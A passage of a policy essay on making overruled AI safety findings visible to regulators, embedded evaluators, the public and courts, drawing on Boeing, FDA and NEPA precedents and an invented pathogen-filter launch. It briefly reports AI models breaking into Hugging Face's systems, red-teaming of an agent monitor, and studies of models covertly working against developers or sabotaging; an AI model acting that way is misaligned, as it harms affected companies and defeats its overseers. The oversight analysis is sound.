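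The bigger difficulty is that the Office may not know there is a disagreement to ask about. A narrow request for "evaluation results for biological risk" could return the filter's failure rate but not the recommendation to delay. The Office would do better to ask for every document in which safety staff advised delaying, restricting or changing a release, together with management's reply. It could send that request to every provider when a major model comes out, even if it has heard no rumours about any of them.

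Invented numbers can illustrate how much a routine request would matter to the earlier example company, which has a turnover of 20 billion euros and faces a maximum fine of 600 million. Suppose management expects a fine of 300 million, a 90% chance that the memo exists, a 20% chance that the Office asks for it and a 40% chance that the Office then imposes the fine. The expected cost of overruling the team is about 22 million euros. If routine requests doubled the chance that the Office asks, the expected cost would be about 43 million, roughly what management hoped to gain by launching early.

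The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission interview people who consent and inspect a very large platform's premises. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models, including Articles 91 to 93, provide for neither power, though both would help to find information nobody had asked for. The articles do allow the Office to hold a dialogue with the provider before requesting access to a model, and to ask about its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures. The provider answers these questions, so the Office hears from the tester only if the provider includes them in the dialogue.

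According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Office received information from providers and held informal compliance dialogues in the year before its powers became enforceable in August 2026, and it still prefers to start with such dialogues. The Office has said they may intensify. They are probably a good way to learn how a company works, but they are less effective for obtaining an embarrassing memo, because the fine for incomplete answers applies to formal requests. WSGR Data Advisor is already telling companies to set up procedures for formal requests, including legal review, so the Office should expect lawyers to have read the answers closely.

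### American bills and the right to an unredacted copy

California nearly adopted a narrower right of access. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The developer would have published a redacted audit report and given the Attorney General the unredacted version on request. The auditor would have had to assess the company's internal controls, including how it had empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance. To assess that honestly, the auditor would have had to consider what happened when those staff objected.

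However, the bill's annual audit could have described a launch decision as late as a year after the launch. The audit would also have measured compliance with the bill's duties, so an auditor who found that management had considered the pathogen memo and reasonably disagreed with it might have had nothing to report.

The laws that followed kept parts of this idea. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division see a developer's almost unredacted safety protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and placed a new oversight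 office in the Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has some experience reviewing information that companies would prefer to withhold. However, a safety protocol describes how a company plans to make decisions, so it would not contain the pathogen memo.

California has since returned to outside checking. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The announcement accompanied a November report that goes further, recommending that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have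 authority to order an emergency shutdown. The shutdown authority would fill the gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation identified, because an official who read an alarming finding could act on it the same day.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to give the Department of Energy, on request, the information it needs to evaluate those systems. This could include code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The bill's examples of such information are all technical, so officials would learn a lot about the model but might not see disagreements about it among the company's staff.

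The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment, and its full name includes the words "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces it to the frontier-oversight part of a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier. For any such law, much depends on whether evaluators may read staff recommendations as well as test models.

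### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The practice is less than a year old. In March 2026, one employee of METR, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues point out that these investigators could not query the model involved and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

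Both companies' chief executives then promised evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company went further because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, and the terms vary a good deal.

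| Evaluator | Access | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Sensitive information in preset categories, which Anthropic applies | Its findings, without a veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports on its methods, conclusions and limits |
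| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected evaluations and safety case documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results on released models only |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out some of the terms on which AI companies give outside assessors access. OpenAI's pilot involves four assessors. Apollo studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that examines model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI has agreed that the fourth, METR, will look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors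 but argues that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Most of these evaluators came to study models, so it is partly luck whether they ever see an overruled finding. But some have already read internal criticism. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages left out of the public version and a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes checking such reports. The year before, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had also shared that team's unredacted draft and let the evaluators interview key employees. Nothing in SB 53 comes as close to giving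 an outsider a dissent record. But Anthropic gave this access voluntarily and could refuse it when a critique is more damaging.

It is much less clear whether employees can speak to evaluators in private. OpenAI lists discussions with its researchers and engineers among the resources it may provide. But Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information based on those discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest. Transluce's published terms cover models, transcripts and documents but do not mention interviews.

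The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee can be mistaken or can pass on gossip. It also creates a problem for the tester in the pathogen case. To confirm that the safety team had recommended a delay, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI, and few people would need to wonder who had talked. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October had asked for clear rules on dealing with outside safety organisations. A guarantee of private conversation would answer part of that request, and it would cost the company very little. (An employee who goes to an authority instead needs different protections.)

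Evaluators also limit what they say publicly. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff to base any comments on AI companies only on public sources. Companies would be unlikely to give METR access without such a rule. The rule also means that if an employee confides in an evaluator, the evaluator will not publish the information outside the agreed reports.

### What happened to the first report under the new terms

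METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of how much an embedded evaluator can pass on. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

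A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the basis of the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. He concedes that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Six people from a nonprofit had therefore read material that a parliamentary committee could not get. The committee can at least call witnesses and embarrass people, while the six readers have no power to fine Anthropic or order it to do anything.

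Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

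METR's published work counts somewhat against the charge of softness. Besides disagreeing with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, METR (2026) found in May that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected changes to the public version. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish that. The point about revocable authority is harder to answer, because even a well-intentioned evaluator has a reason to be cautious about criticizing the company if it could soon lose access.

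Funding raises a similar worry. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access.

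Anthropic compares its arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Both work on site, but a bank examiner acts for the state under a statute, and the bank cannot end the examination or redact the report to the agency. Charnock and colleagues recommend an intermediate arrangement, in which evaluators take serious unresolved concerns first to the company's board or a similar body, and to a government body if that fails. Transluce already has the first step, since OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete findings. If an evaluator could also send an overruled recommendation to the AI Office or a state agency without the company's consent, *v* would rise for a reader with real powers.

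### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

Aviation has tried another way of giving a regulator a view inside a company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt with it directly. In 2009, Boeing moved to a newer arrangement, in which the company selected the engineers and managed them as a unit. By the late 2010s, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw it.

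These engineers had expertise, full access and a formal duty to the regulator, which is more than any embedded evaluator has today. The system still failed badly with the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had seen warning signs. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

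The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that authorised engineers had known of some of these concerns but had not passed them to the FAA. It also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised engineers who responded reported undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Their salaries and careers depended on Boeing, so a formal duty to the FAA offered little protection.

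Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the engineers whom manufacturers of large airliners select, and must assign its own specialists to advise them. Supervisors who interfere with the engineers' work face civil penalties, and manufacturers may not forbid authorised engineers to contact the FAA.

The same law called for a panel of outside experts, which reported in February 2024 after conducting more than 250 interviews and reviewing over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who goes first in a layoff, and some employees still hesitated to report safety concerns.

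An AI law could easily copy the right to contact the regulator, and this would help in the pathogen case because the tester could call the AI Office before the launch. Retaliation through pay and promotion is harder to detect. A regulator would notice if a company dismissed a tester the week after such a call, but not if the tester's bonus shrank a little each year. Boeing's experience supports having an outsider routinely ask for the record, so that handing it over doesn't mark anyone as disloyal.

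### Whether the regulator would read the file and act

The most practical objection is that regulators have too few people. In assessing one blueprint for American rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a required assessment is only as binding as the capacity of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation allows. The agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute adds that, because there are roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

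The workload of reviewing dissent records looks manageable. Suppose each of five companies produced 50 entries a year, twice the highest yearly total on the nuclear regulator's chart of non-concurrences. At two hours each, reading all 250 would take 500 hours, less than a third of one person's working year. If ten entries each needed three specialists for four weeks of follow-up, that would add 120 weeks of work, or between two and three full-time people. A small agency could do this if it could hire the specialists, who can earn far more at the companies they would be investigating.

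People reasonably worry more about capture. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on a 737 MAX safety issue after Boeing objected, so a regulator's managers can overrule a safety finding just as a company's can. In a similar case in banking, Carmen Segarra, an examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who worked inside Goldman Sachs, concluded in 2012 that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra said that managers at the New York Fed pressed her to soften this conclusion and then fired her. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her in retaliation, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

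Expertise in frontier AI is so scarce that the same people move between all sides. Of those who worked on the November report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. METR gives technical assistance to the AI Office while working inside the companies that the Office regulates. None of this proves bias, and a regulator without such people would understand very little of what it read. But the overlap makes it sensible to require cooling-off periods and to bar evaluators from owning shares in the companies.

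A regulator can also read and understand everything and still act too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough. A deadline would have helped more than further access. For a dissent about catastrophic risk, the law could require the regulator to reply in writing within, say, ten working days, even if only to state that it would take no action. An official who had to sign that statement below the tester's objection would have a reason to read the objection carefully.

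## Publishing safety findings that management overruled

An official who has to sign a refusal to act will probably take more care if the public can also read it. Publication would let far more outsiders see the tester's finding and objection, including journalists, customers, investors and legislators, though most of them would have no power over the company.

### What companies must publish now

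SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also include their risk summaries. Developers may publish the report as part of a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a model's release. No developer has to disclose that staff advised against the release.

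New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same gap. The amendments in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeat California's list of contents almost word for word.

Illinois comes closest to an exception because it will require yearly audits from January 2028. California and New York have no equivalent, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the law, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements and explain the reason for it. The company then has 30 days to publish the audit report, with redactions.

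One of those requirements is that a company follow its own safety framework. If the framework gave the safety team a veto and executives ignored it, the published audit should include their reasons. In the hypothetical pathogen case, however, the executives had the right to decide, so they did not violate the framework. The Illinois auditor, like SB 1047's, would still examine the powers of senior compliance staff and could mention the memo in that part of the audit.

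In Europe, the Code of Practice's transparency chapter recommends that providers publish their model documentation but does not require it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues goes further. Where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, providers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, including a high-level description of the results and safeguards. They may leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Providers give the fuller account of their decision to go ahead to the AI Office, so the public summary can omit any delay that safety staff recommended.

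Journalists can't fill these gaps with a public-records request. The California Legislature exempted three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, companies' assessments of the risk from internal use, and reports from covered employees (the staff responsible for handling the risk of such incidents). The Legislature's stated reason is that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That justifies withholding some passages, but the exemption covers whole documents, including any sentence recording that management refused a recommendation. From January 2027, OES must give the Legislature a yearly report on incidents that anonymises and combines the companies' information. SB 53 requires no such report on the internal-use summaries.

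### When a reassuring report becomes a violation

SB 53 does not require a company to publish an overruled finding, but it can make hiding one illegal. It bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. Both bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith.

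Suppose the company in the pathogen case is considering three sentences for its system card:

- "We tested the model for biological risk and added a filter."
- "Our safety team reviewed the model before release."
- "Our filter reliably blocks requests for help with pathogens."

The first sentence is true and implies little. The second is also true, but many readers would infer that the team approved. The third conflicts with a test in which about one dangerous request in twenty got through, and would be the easiest for the Attorney General to challenge.

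The company would answer that its account checks made the system safe overall, so its confidence was honest and reasonable. The tester had written in the dissent record that nobody had tested those checks, and that entry would badly damage this defence. Without it, the Attorney General would have to rely on the test results and whatever the executives remembered.

US securities law offers a guide to the second sentence. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a company that honestly believes it is obeying the law, and says so, may still mislead investors if it omits that its own lawyers advised the opposite. But it would not have to mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved. By analogy, hiding the whole safety team's recommendation is legally riskier than hiding one engineer's doubts. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Court held that pure silence does not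 violate the main rule against misleading statements to investors, but a half-truth can. California courts don't have to read SB 53 the same way, but lawyers on both sides would surely cite these cases.

This indirect route is weak because the company chooses the wording. A careful lawyer would delete the second and third sentences, and the public would learn less than before. The company would still have to summarise its test results, so it could not easily leave out the filter's failures altogether. The penalty is also small, at most two million dollars even if a court counted the two bad sentences as separate violations.

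The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and admitted that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

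The dispute was about the framework's wording, and the Midas Project started it without needing a leaked memo. But once a company publicly cites its experts' judgement, it matters whether any of those experts disagreed. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The office has been more open about a different case. On 29 September, it served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that investigators want details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, but does not connect the subpoena with the false-statement rule. SB 53 did not cover the break-in itself, an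 omission that the law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, called a mistake (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

A Florida lawsuit comes closer to the pathogen case, although it does not rest on SB 53. In June 2026 the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived the public about the product's dangers (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If a court accepts that argument, companies will have a stronger reason to check their public statements against their internal files.

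### Drug approvals that come with the dissent attached

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published its staff's disagreements for years. Under the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, the agency must publish its approval file for a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it. The file includes a summary review, which the agency must post within 48 hours unless it needs redaction. The review must give the conclusions of every discipline involved, such as statistics and toxicology, note disagreements within the review team, describe how the agency resolved them, and explain any refusal to concur.

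Two other rules protect the people who write these documents. Once a scientific review is final, neither the reviewer nor management may alter it. The published file names employees who took part in the decision only if they consent.

The approval of eteplirsen, a drug for the fatal muscle disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how much an outsider can learn. The disease prevents boys from making enough dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. In 12 treated patients, average dystrophin rose from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of the normal level after 48 weeks. The FDA's review team thought this too little to predict a benefit. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, disagreed and decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had sided with the reviewers, appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who deferred to Woodcock.

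The FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016 and published the dispute, including Unger's appeal. Everyone involved had known that the dispute would be published, and publication did not reverse the decision. But it gave doctors and insurers the reviewers' reasoning along with the approval. Within weeks Anthem, a large American insurer, declined to cover the drug because it saw no proven clinical benefit. Anthem might have reached that conclusion from the trial data alone, but insurers can raise *a* because they can act on a finding without asking a regulator.

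The disagreement over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, became public before the FDA decided whether to approve it. In November 2020 the agency's outside advisers received a critical review by an FDA statistician along with a much more favourable assessment. Ten of the 11 advisers voted that the main trial did not provide primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021. Three advisers resigned, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later restricted coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials. The manufacturer announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. The timing suggests that early disclosure gives opponents more evidence to use against a decision, though the advisers' vote and the weak trial results probably mattered more than the statistician's review.

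The FDA's rule shows that an organisation can publish disagreement about a dangerous product without giving up the authority to decide. But the dissenters whose views are published work for the regulator, and the law does not make the manufacturer's own safety memos public. An AI law that copied the rule would require a company to publish criticism of a product it is trying to sell, so companies would resist it much harder than the FDA has.

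### The rule on opposing views

From 1978, regulations under NEPA, the US environmental law behind Taylor's theory, required agencies to discuss responsible opposing views in their environmental impact statements. If a draft did not adequately address such a view, the agency had to discuss it in the final version and respond to the issues it raised. The rule did not specify whose views counted, so it could cover those of the agency's own scientists.

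In 2003, the Bureau of Land Management was preparing to loosen its rules for grazing on public land in the American West. Its specialists wrote in an internal draft that the changes would cause slow, long-term harm to wildlife, but managers removed that conclusion before publication. Two of the specialists, by then retired, described the rewriting to the *Los Angeles Times* in 2005. The agency adopted the new rules in 2006, and a federal court blocked them in 2007. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that result under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), partly because the agency had not addressed its own experts' concerns.

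Managers had deleted the conclusion, so the opposing-views rule alone did not expose it. People who knew about the original had to speak up. The rule then helped opponents use the missing discussion as grounds to block the decision. A duty for AI companies to publish would similarly depend on a record that management can't quietly edit.

This protection is weaker today. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations, including the opposing-views rule, effective 11 April 2025. The statute still requires agencies to consult other federal agencies with relevant expertise and to make environmental agencies' comments public. This keeps some disagreement between agencies on the record, but it does not create a general duty to answer a dissenting scientist. Each agency now follows its own procedures, and several no longer routinely publish a draft for comment. In *Seven County*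 (May 2025), the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an impact statement should contain. A court can still rule against an agency that ignores its own experts if it finds the decision arbitrary, but challengers no longer have a clear rule to cite.

### Whether staff would soften their findings

Testers may soften their memos if they expect them to be made public. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. For years the committee taped its meetings while most members believed nobody kept the transcripts. In 1993 the members learned that the transcripts existed, and the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

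In a 2008 study, Meade and Stasavage compared the meetings before and after the change and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the proposals of the chairman, Alan Greenspan. In 2018 Hansen, McMahon and Prat used software to analyse what members talked about. They too found more conformity, but also that less experienced members, who had the most reputation to build, prepared more thoroughly. Their measure of influence suggested that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

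Unlike central bankers, safety staff work for a company that can dismiss them. In October, OpenAI's dismissed safety employees described a fear of speaking, which would probably make conformity worse than at the Fed. The FDA's ban on altering a final review offers partial protection, since a manager can't ask for a milder version once publication is near. Withholding names also helps, although colleagues on a team of five will usually guess who wrote a finding.

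If staff have to record their recommendation before management announces its decision, they can't yet know whether it will become public, though they will know that it might. Some softening of their recommendations therefore seems unavoidable. A company could reduce it by letting staff discuss early doubts privately and publishing only formal recommendations that management has rejected.

### Dangerous details and trade secrets

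Publishing the pathogen memo in full would be reckless, because the memo identifies the step the model helps with. Even the filter's failure rate is useful to an attacker. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries 14 times has about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^14). An attacker who didn't know the rate might give up after five attempts.

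Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw in private, then publish the details after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. A safety law could treat a weak filter the same way, withholding the number for 90 days but disclosing on the day of release that staff had advised a delay. The biological details should stay out of the public version permanently, because fixing the filter would not make them safe to publish.

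Trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence. SB 53 already lets companies redact them, and the FDA publishes its reviewers' disagreements while withholding manufacturers' secrets. A competitor learns little from knowing that a safety team wanted three more months. Some of the evidence behind a finding could be valuable, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's October assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Companies should be allowed to remove evidence, but never the recommendation, the decision or the fact that the two conflicted. A regulator would need to check the redactions against the full text, because companies could claim that embarrassing passages are trade secrets.

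### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government has fairly wide freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, as long as the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Courts demand a much stronger justification for requiring other kinds of speech. The central problem is whether an overruled finding counts as uncontroversial, since the staff and the chief executive disagree about it.

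Recent decisions give companies some promising First Amendment arguments. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X Corp. against a California law that required social media platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the same court objected to a requirement that companies assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material online. Companies had to give those assessments to the state on request, so sending a finding only to a regulator does not automatically avoid the First Amendment problem.

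Two later disputes concern disclosure duties closer to those in AI law. Business groups challenged California's climate disclosure laws. In November 2025, while it considered an appeal, the Ninth Circuit paused the law that requires companies to report climate-related financial risks but declined to pause the one that requires them to report greenhouse gas emissions. An emissions figure is easier to call a plain fact than an account of risk is, although the court's brief order did not give that as its reason. In December 2025 the AI company xAI sued over another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and argued that it compels speech and takes trade secrets. The same month, the president ordered the Commerce Department to look for state AI laws whose disclosure duties might violate the First Amendment.

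A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring companies to report only what happened, such as "Our safety staff recommended a three-month delay, and we released the model without it." Requiring a company to declare that its model is unacceptably dangerous would force it to express an opinion it rejects. In 2014, a federal appeals court struck down, for a similar reason, the part of a rule that required companies to describe their products as not found to be "conflict free".

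A narrower law would apply only when a company makes public claims about its model's safety. The disclosure would correct a possible half-truth, which is close to the original purpose of *Zauderer*, a case about misleading advertising. A company could avoid the duty by making no safety claims, but SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to summarise their risk assessments. The ban on misleading statements is even easier to defend, since the First Amendment gives misleading commercial speech very little protection. However, a court could decide that statements about catastrophic risk are not commercial speech.

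### Choosing what to publish

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Requiring companies to publish overruled findings fits that approach, because management still makes the decision. Legislators could choose among at least four forms of this requirement.

| Form | What readers learn | Main weakness |
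|---|---|---|
| Full text at release | The finding in the staff's own words, with the reply | It can help attackers and competitors |
| Redacted text at release | What staff recommended, what management did and why | The company may cut too much |
| Full text after a delay | Almost everything, eventually | The harm may come first |
| Bare count | How often management overruled staff | Readers can't tell a grave warning from a quibble |

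Publishing only the number of overruled findings takes little effort and reveals almost no dangerous information, but it doesn't show how serious the findings were. A company that reports three might have rejected three suggestions about wording, or two suggestions about wording and a memo about pathogens. The number would mostly be useful to a regulator, who could ask to see the findings.

A publication delay has to suit the speed of the industry. The Fed's five-year delay would be far too long, since a company may have replaced a model several times by then, but a few weeks would do little to protect a company still repairing its safeguards.

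The most workable choice is probably a short redacted notice at release, with more detail after 90 days and the full text available to a regulator from the start. For the invented case, the notice might read:

> **Overruled finding 041.** On 10 March we released this model against the recommendation of our safety team. The team found that the model gives usable help with one step in making a pathogen, and that the filter meant to block such requests sometimes fails. It recommended waiting three months and rebuilding the filter. The chief executive decided to release the model because account checks should stop people from making repeated attempts. We had not tested those checks at the time, and the author of the finding still disagrees with the decision. We will publish the test results by 17 April. We will publish the filter's failure rate when we have rebuilt the filter, or on 8 June if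 that comes first. We will not publish the name of the pathogen or the step involved, but the regulator has the full text.

The notice gives journalists a date on which to ask about the account checks, and it gives a hospital or school considering buying access a reason to wait. It is also short enough for the chief executive to read before the launch and imagine how it would look on a front page.

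## Making safety documents available in lawsuits

The notice, the memo and the dissent record could all become court exhibits. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which one party can compel the other to hand over relevant documents. In the United States it covers far more of a company's files than SB 53 does, and a party can obtain the memo without already knowing it exists. The main drawback is that discovery usually begins after somebody has been hurt.

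### How an internal warning reaches a jury

Suppose that eight months after the launch, someone uses the model to help make the pathogen. Several people die, and one victim's family sues the developer in an American court.

The family must write its complaint before seeing any of the company's files, but the complaint has to allege enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. Internet companies have often won at this stage under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects them from liability for what other people post. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) describes how courts in New Mexico and California still let claims about the design of Meta's platforms proceed, and concludes that "discovery is where the cases were won". An AI developer would probably have more trouble using Section 230. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook,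 Sidestep Free Speech Shield* points out that a model's output comes from the company's own algorithm and training data, so the company can't easily present itself as a neutral host.

Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant documents, and its lawyers usually send staff an instruction called a litigation hold. Until then, the company can mostly delete files on its normal schedule. A developer that erases internal messages after six months would have deleted the memo before the attack, probably without breaking any rule.

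If the memo survives, the family can ask for it. The federal rules allow requests for any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, so the family could request every document in which staff advised delaying the release. Its lawyers could also question the tester under oath, which the AI Office cannot do. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that many algorithms are hard to obtain in discovery because they are proprietary. A memo in plain English should be easier to get than source code, since the judge can order both sides to keep it confidential and have the biological details blacked out. Under such an order, though, the family's lawyers may read the memo years before the public does, and the public may never see it if the case settles.

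The company may then claim legal privilege, a rule that lets it withhold certain documents, such as confidential legal advice. It has to list the documents it withholds, and the judge can read any that are disputed in private. Copying a lawyer into the pathogen memo would not normally protect it, because the tester wrote it to advise on a launch, not to get legal advice.

At trial, the family would use the memo to prove that the filter failed about one time in twenty and that the company knew this before launch. An expert could establish the failure rate by testing the model, but the company's knowledge is much harder to prove without a document.

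### Why knowledge raises the cost

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a risk it should have foreseen. Without the memo, the developer could argue that nobody expected the filter to fail in this way. The memo would badly weaken that argument. It would also show the jury that the developer could have waited three months and rebuilt the filter, but chose not to.

Knowledge of a danger can also lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in "conscious disregard" of other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have had that state of mind or approved the conduct. A warning that went no higher than a junior manager might therefore not be enough. The invented dissent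 record would be enough, because it includes the chief executive's reply, written four days before the release.

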